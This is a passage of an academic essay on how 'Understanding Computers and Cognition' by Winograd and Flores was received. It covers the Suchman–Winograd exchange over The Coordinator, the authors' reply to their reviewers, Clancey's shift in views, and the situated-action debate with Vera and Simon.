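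Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied that Suchman had mistaken a practical tool for a complete account of human behaviour. He said that he and Flores had never claimed that any theory could capture all of social life, and had asked only how to "augment people's capacity to act". Computers can work only with explicit categories, so anyone who builds software must choose some.

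Winograd's main argument is an analogy with bookkeeping. His grandfather ran a small business out of his pocket, putting in what customers paid and taking out what he owed. As the business grew, he needed proper records, both for himself and for the tax authorities. If every firm kept accounts in its own way, two firms could hardly do business. Winograd thinks promises in a large organisation are similar. People who see each other every day can manage without a shared structure, but ten thousand employees around the world cannot.

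The analogy shows that a standard form can make cooperation possible, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of control. One detail even supports Suchman. Winograd mentions that his grandfather became more cautious about people pocketing money once he had an employee or two. The records that help a business coordinate its work also help the owner watch the staff. Winograd had made a similar point in 1987, when he listed authority and conflicting interests among the matters that the language/action perspective leaves out, and warned that new technology could make it easier to monitor performance in detail.

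By 1995 the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work* had published twelve commentaries on the dispute, and Suchman replied to them and to Winograd. She did not object to categories in themselves, and agreed that they could help people as well as constrain them. She asked who defines them, and for whom. She thought that Winograd and Flores had described organisations' problems as managers see them. This was not oppressive in itself, but they had presented the managers' view as universal, which hid everybody else's. When Winograd wrote that the program made coordination "effective", he left out that people in the same organisation may want different things from it.

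This is her best argument, and Winograd's reply was already open to it. He had written that the question is "not whether to impose standardized regimes, but how to do so ..." which assumes that whoever imposes them has the right to.

Suchman's position was weaker on the facts. She acknowledged that she had based her criticism on what the designers had written and had not studied the program in use. The field reports she had cited in 1993 described people who used some parts of The Coordinator and ignored others. She took this as a sign that the program's success came more from its adaptability than from its theory. But people who can ignore a scheme of categories are not firmly controlled by it, so the reports also suggest that the program disciplined its users less than she feared.

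By the end, the two agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both held that no set of categories captures everything that matters to people at work, and that people should help design the systems that describe their work. Winograd also granted that explicit tracking suits some kinds of work better than others. It had worked much better for managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory, who were used to less structure.

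Winograd and Suchman disagreed on how far participation should go. Winograd described a graphical tool that let employees help lay out the flow of their own work. Suchman wanted employees to be able to question even an effective system if they objected to what it was effective at. Neither offered evidence about what happens when the person making a request has power over the person who receives it. The Coordinator gave Paul the option to decline his manager's request, but only a study of the program in use could have shown whether people in his position felt free to do so.

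## Why readers of the same book disagreed

Winograd and Flores also had a general defence, which they could use against any reviewer, whatever the objection. They applied the book's theory of language to the reviews and used it to explain why people had read the same 207 pages so differently. A set of online study notes summarises this part of the reply. A language model helped to edit the notes, and they come with a warning about possible mistakes, so they are a better guide to the gist of the reply than to its wording. Set out in steps, the defence they describe is roughly this:

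1. Language does not carry information from one person to another. It prompts the listener to form an understanding.
2. That understanding depends on what the listener brings to it, including practices, concerns and a history.
3. People get much of this from a tradition, and the reviewers came from different traditions.
4. So the reviewers in effect read different books, and it is no surprise that they disagreed.

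Winograd and Flores complain that computers designed on a mistaken theory can represent communication only as "the transferring of information", in a passage that Daily Improvisation's *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017) reproduces. They also expected some readers to struggle, warning in their opening lines that the book does not proceed as readers of science and engineering would expect.

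According to the notes, Winograd and Flores also argue in their reply that people change a tradition by taking part in it, but do not choose or design it. They add that it would be foolish to ignore a tradition's power just because nobody can define it precisely. This is a defence against the complaint that the rationalistic tradition, the book's main target, is too vague to criticise.

### Whether a tradition needs a definition

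The claim is partly reasonable, since historians write usefully about Romanticism without agreeing on a definition. But critics of a tradition need some way to tell what belongs to it. Otherwise they can attribute any view to it and dismiss every counterexample as an exception.

Sandberg and Wielinga had argued that hardly anyone in cognitive science ever believed that a program's data structures matched structures in the mind. Clancey replied in *Representations of Knowing* (1992) with a long series of quotations from the field's own books and papers. In 1972 Newell and Simon had admitted to "a strong premonition" that human thought was organised much like their production systems, which are programs made of condition-and-action rules. The linguist Joan Bresnan had written that all theories of how the mind represents language presuppose stored knowledge structures of some kind.

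Quotations like these support Winograd and Flores's case better than the general claim does, because a sceptic can check them. They show that many researchers took stored representations for granted, but not that these researchers shared everything else Winograd and Flores included in the rationalistic tradition, such as a particular theory of how words get their meaning.

### Explaining a critic and answering one

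The defence begins with a stronger claim than it needs. If someone hears that a meeting has moved to room 12 and goes there, it is natural to say that the sentence gave them information. Winograd and Flores need only the weaker claim that people with different backgrounds sometimes understand the same words differently.

That weaker claim is true, and the later literature has good examples. Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, points out that a programmer may take "situated" to mean that a program's behaviour depends on its input. Every program is situated in that sense, so critics of AI who use the word seem to be making an empty objection.

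Clancey (1997) gives another case in *The Conceptual Nature of Knowledge, Situations, and Activity*. Jean Lave, who studied how people use arithmetic in everyday life, had written that building models of correct thinking out of "scientific" knowledge was a cultural act. She was thinking of shoppers who might do badly on a mathematics test but could compare two packages well enough in the store. Patrick Hayes and two colleagues read the sentence as saying that science is only a kind of myth-making. Clancey thinks the two sides were arguing about different things, since Lave was criticising one use of mathematical theory and her critics were defending science as a whole.

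Two people can understand a sentence the same way and disagree about whether it is true. Claire O'Malley, for example, accepted that language depends on a shared background but still thought that words must somehow refer to the world.

Even when a critic's background explains an objection, the objection still needs an answer. A reader trained in logic may be quicker than others to ask whether the book proves that something is impossible or only that it is hard, but the question is a good one whoever asks it. Similarly, Winograd's disappointment with KRL and Flores's reading of Heidegger help explain why they wrote the book, but that doesn't refute it.

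The German reviewers Mohnhaupt and Rehkämper mocked Heidegger's vocabulary at some length. They also complained that the book collected loose terms from several philosophies without any "bridging principles" to connect them, and that it denounced a great deal while offering few solid alternatives. Riegler suggests that many readers found the revolution it proposed too radical, or perhaps just too threatening to their own positions, to give the book the commitment it asked for. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection that the book lacks bridging principles.

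Explaining how someone came to disagree is useful when they have misread the text, if the author also shows what the text says. Clancey did both in his exchange with Sandberg and Wielinga. Sandberg and Wielinga had taken a proposal for "cognitive apprenticeship", in which students learn ideas by using them in real work, as a proposal to stop teaching general theories. Clancey explained that they had confused how a teacher presents ideas with which ideas the teacher presents, and pointed out that the proposal was a way of teaching abstractions. Readers can check both accounts against the proposal to decide who is right.

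The study notes also report that Winograd and Flores asked readers to listen more seriously, by looking for a way to make sense of an apparent absurdity instead of judging the logic of the argument. This is good advice for a first reading of any difficult book, but it would not work as a replacement for judging the argument, because a patient enough reader can make sense of almost anything.

### Could any review have counted against the theory?

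Winograd and Flores said that the reviews differed because the reviewers came from different traditions. In this general form, their theory fits every possible outcome, so the disagreement is no evidence for it. If all four reviews had been hostile, they could have said that the rationalistic tradition was as powerful as they had claimed. If all four had been favourable, they could have said that the reviewers shared enough of their background to understand the book.

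A more specific version of this claim can be tested. If background shapes reading, people with the same training should misread the same passages in the same ways. If readers instead simply take in what a text contains, and differ only through carelessness, their mistakes should be scattered.

Later responses to the book differed by field. Riegler reports that AI researchers treated it as an attack on their field and then mostly ignored it. Researchers in human-computer interaction took more interest, but in their retrospectives they remember it mainly for the controversy between the language/action perspective and situated action. One of these researchers, Giorgio De Michelis, wrote that the book led many designers of software for cooperative work to study philosophers such as Husserl, Heidegger and Gadamer. Riegler himself is a constructivist, one of those who hold that people build the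 world they know rather than copying it. He reads the book as a key work of constructivism with Maturana at its centre, and regrets that hardly anyone else has done so. He sets speech act theory aside in a sentence, although The Coordinator was built on it.

This is the best case for the authors, but it also has a simpler explanation. The book covers biology, philosophy, language and office software, and readers may just have gone to the chapters they could use. They could then have come away with different things even if they understood every sentence alike.

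A prediction made in advance would be more convincing, and Clancey came close to making one. In *Review of Rosenfield's The Invention of Memory*, Clancey (1991) said which AI researchers would have trouble with Israel Rosenfield's book, which rejected the idea of memory as a store of records. They included those who believed that existing programs already explained how one event reminds people of another, and those who thought that neural networks showed how the brain distributes stored knowledge. He also predicted their reply: "But that's just what program X can do!" He did not test this, but someone could have, by asking researchers about their views before giving them the book.

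The symposium is too small for such a test, and one of its reviewers, Clancey, fits the theory poorly. By 1987 he had spent more than a decade building the kind of program that the book criticised, which should have made him one of its least sympathetic readers. Yet he called the report version of his review "a favorable interpretation". Suchman's interests were much closer to those of Winograd and Flores, but Suchman (1995) still objected that they had presented managers' concerns as everybody's. The theory can accommodate Clancey and Suchman with a more detailed account of their backgrounds, but then it explains their verdicts only after the fact.

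Winograd is the hardest case for a strict version of the theory, in which readers can understand only what their tradition has prepared them for, because he learned from Dreyfus after programming SHRDLU. He and Flores presumably didn't hold so strict a view, since they wrote a book to change people's minds. But if they accept that readers can see past their own tradition, they have to consider that a critic may have done so and still found the argument weak.

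### How the field took criticism

West and Travis thought the book's reception, both public and private, showed the field's "hypersensitivity" to any challenge. They believed that most AI researchers dismissed the book as one more polemic and so missed the chance to examine their own assumptions. They saw similar reactions to *The Emperor's New Mind*, the physicist Roger Penrose's 1989 book against the idea that minds are computers.

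Scientists use metaphors to explore what they don't understand, and normally drop or refine them as they learn more. To explain the disagreement, West and Travis suggested that some metaphors instead become so common that people forget they are metaphors. They called these "paraphors" and suspected that the comparison of the mind to a computer had become one. Someone who questions a paraphor seems to deny a fact, and colleagues start to sort each other into true believers and heretics.

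This would explain why some people had called Winograd a "turncoat". But West and Travis do not say who made the private comments or how many people did, and they quote nothing from the published reviews to illustrate the hypersensitivity. They were also arguing for alternatives to the computer metaphor, so they had a reason to find the field closed-minded. And there is a risk of treating every sharp objection as hypersensitivity, in which case AI researchers could not defend themselves without seeming to confirm the charge.

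The journal's conduct counts against the broader charge. *Artificial Intelligence* was the field's leading journal, and it gave nearly fifty pages to a book that called the field's foundations mistaken, including a closing reply by Winograd and Flores. Not all the reviews were hostile. In 1989 Clancey listed the book and his own review among the criticisms by insiders who had joined Dreyfus. According to the study notes, Winograd and Flores quoted with approval his remark that the book was against illusion, not technology. In 1991 the journal published Clancey's 44-page review of Rosenfield, which attacked the idea that memory consists of stored descriptions, and Brooks's paper on intelligence without representation.

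The journal's editors may have been more open to the book than its readers were. Riegler found that, apart from the four reviews, the core of symbolic AI paid the book little attention. He notes that a 2008 *Handbook of Knowledge Representation* never mentions Winograd, although he had helped to create one of the early representation languages. If this is typical, the book's critics in AI were more uninterested than hypersensitive, at least after the first year or two.

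In 1994 MIT Press reprinted the exchange in a collection of reviews from the journal. Two of the collection's three editors, Clancey and Stefik, had reviewed "Understanding Computers and Cognition" in 1987. The editors divided the collection by theory of mind, putting the exchange under "Situated Action" and reviews of books by Zenon Pylyshyn and Allen Newell under "Symbolic Models of Mind". By then, at least these editors saw the book as part of a rival research programme, no longer just as an attack on the existing one.

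One shouldn't read too much into the heading. The same part of the collection contains Stefik's review of *The Sciences of the Artificial* by Herbert Simon, one of the best-known defenders of symbolic models. The heading also puts Winograd and Flores under a term associated with Suchman at a time when she and Winograd were publicly arguing about The Coordinator.

### Clancey's change of direction

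Clancey's views changed greatly between the review and the reprint. He joined the project that built Mycin, a program for recommending antibiotics, in January 1975. One of its rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under seven. Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct, and that he wondered how the program could understand it if he didn't. Yet he labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He and his colleagues recognized that a doctor knew more than the program, but they assumed that the additional knowledge consisted of more rules.

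He writes that "more than a decade would pass" before he realised that possessing a representation is not the same as being intelligent. That puts the change around the time of the symposium or later. By 1989 he had left Stanford for the Institute for Research on Learning and was asking whether the knowledge people attributed to a robot was in the robot, in its designer's specification or in the eye of an observer. One of his examples was AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program. Cohen wanted it to produce new pictures of people in a garden, so he could not describe the pictures to it beforehand, and any description of the world he built in would limit what it could draw. This is very close to the book's premise that a program has only the objects and properties its designers selected.

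Clancey does not say that reviewing the book converted him. In *Guidon-Manage Revisited*, he credits a 1988 analysis of learning by John Seely Brown and others, along with work by social scientists on the design of computer systems. The book did influence his vocabulary. In *Practice Cannot be Reduced to Theory*, Clancey (1995) cites it for the phrase "rationalist position" and explains why people who hold that position find the alternative so hard to grasp. Their concepts of knowledge, memory, perception and representation depend on one another, so they cannot change one without changing the rest.

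This resembles the defence in the reply, but Clancey drew a more practical lesson from it. He thought critics of AI had often failed because they did not put their arguments in the language of computer models, and that building alternative programs would help more than further philosophy.

### The dispute with Vera and Simon

In January 1993 the journal *Cognitive Science* published a special issue on situated action. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon defended symbolic models, and Clancey was among those who replied. Vera and Simon held, as their opponents quote them, that symbol systems had already described and simulated complex human behaviour effectively, including driving a car. They also counted Brooks's robots as "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". Four years earlier, Clancey had described how programmers could make this kind of criticism disappear by absorbing it into what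 they already believed.

Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, accused Vera and Simon of a category error. He argued that people write symbols, read them and take them to mean something. A neuroscientist may find patterns in a person's brain that correspond to things in the world, but that person does not read the patterns. Clancey made the same point about DNA, which they had called symbolic. A biologist can interpret it as a code, but the organism does not. He added that a term covering vending machines, cats and people was too broad to help anyone design a better robot.

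He thought symbolic models described patterns in human behaviour well, were valuable for teaching and could control a useful robot in a stable environment. He denied only that such a model was the mechanism that produced the behaviour in people. Vera and Simon replied that his assertions had almost no empirical evidence behind them, and told their critics to "get out of the armchair".

In *Situated Cognition*, the philosopher Peter Slezak (1994) noticed that each side accused the other of misrepresentation. He compared the dispute to those described by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, in which two schools talk past each other because they disagree about what counts as a problem. Slezak argued that telling people to collect more data doesn't help in such a case, since both sides can accept the same data.

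Slezak also went through the arguments themselves and found that Vera and Simon were right about many of them. In one example, a dieter who had studied calculus measured out a portion of cottage cheese by physically dividing it instead of multiplying fractions. James Greeno had taken this to show that the dieter's reasoning was not symbolic. Slezak replied that it shows only that the dieter did not consciously use symbols, and that the symbolic theory had always been about unconscious processes.

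Slezak also thought that some writing about situated action had changed the subject from building minds in machines to designing machines for people to use. One of the phrases he quotes as an example, "mutual intelligibility in the collaborative pursuit of a goal", comes from the second page of Stefik and Bobrow's review. It is unclear from the phrase alone whether they were endorsing the idea or describing it. Winograd and Flores had openly recommended the change of subject, so it was not always an evasion.

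However, Slezak sided with Clancey on the charge of a category error. Newell had once explained the theory of symbol systems by pointing out that people use symbols all the time, such as books, or a fish to stand for Christianity. A fish stands for Christianity because people interpret it that way, but there is nobody inside the brain to do the interpreting. Vera and Simon had answered Clancey by distinguishing five kinds of symbol and saying that symbols are patterns that denote things. Slezak objected that they had taken denotation for granted, when philosophers had been trying for a decade to explain how a pattern in the head could denote anything.
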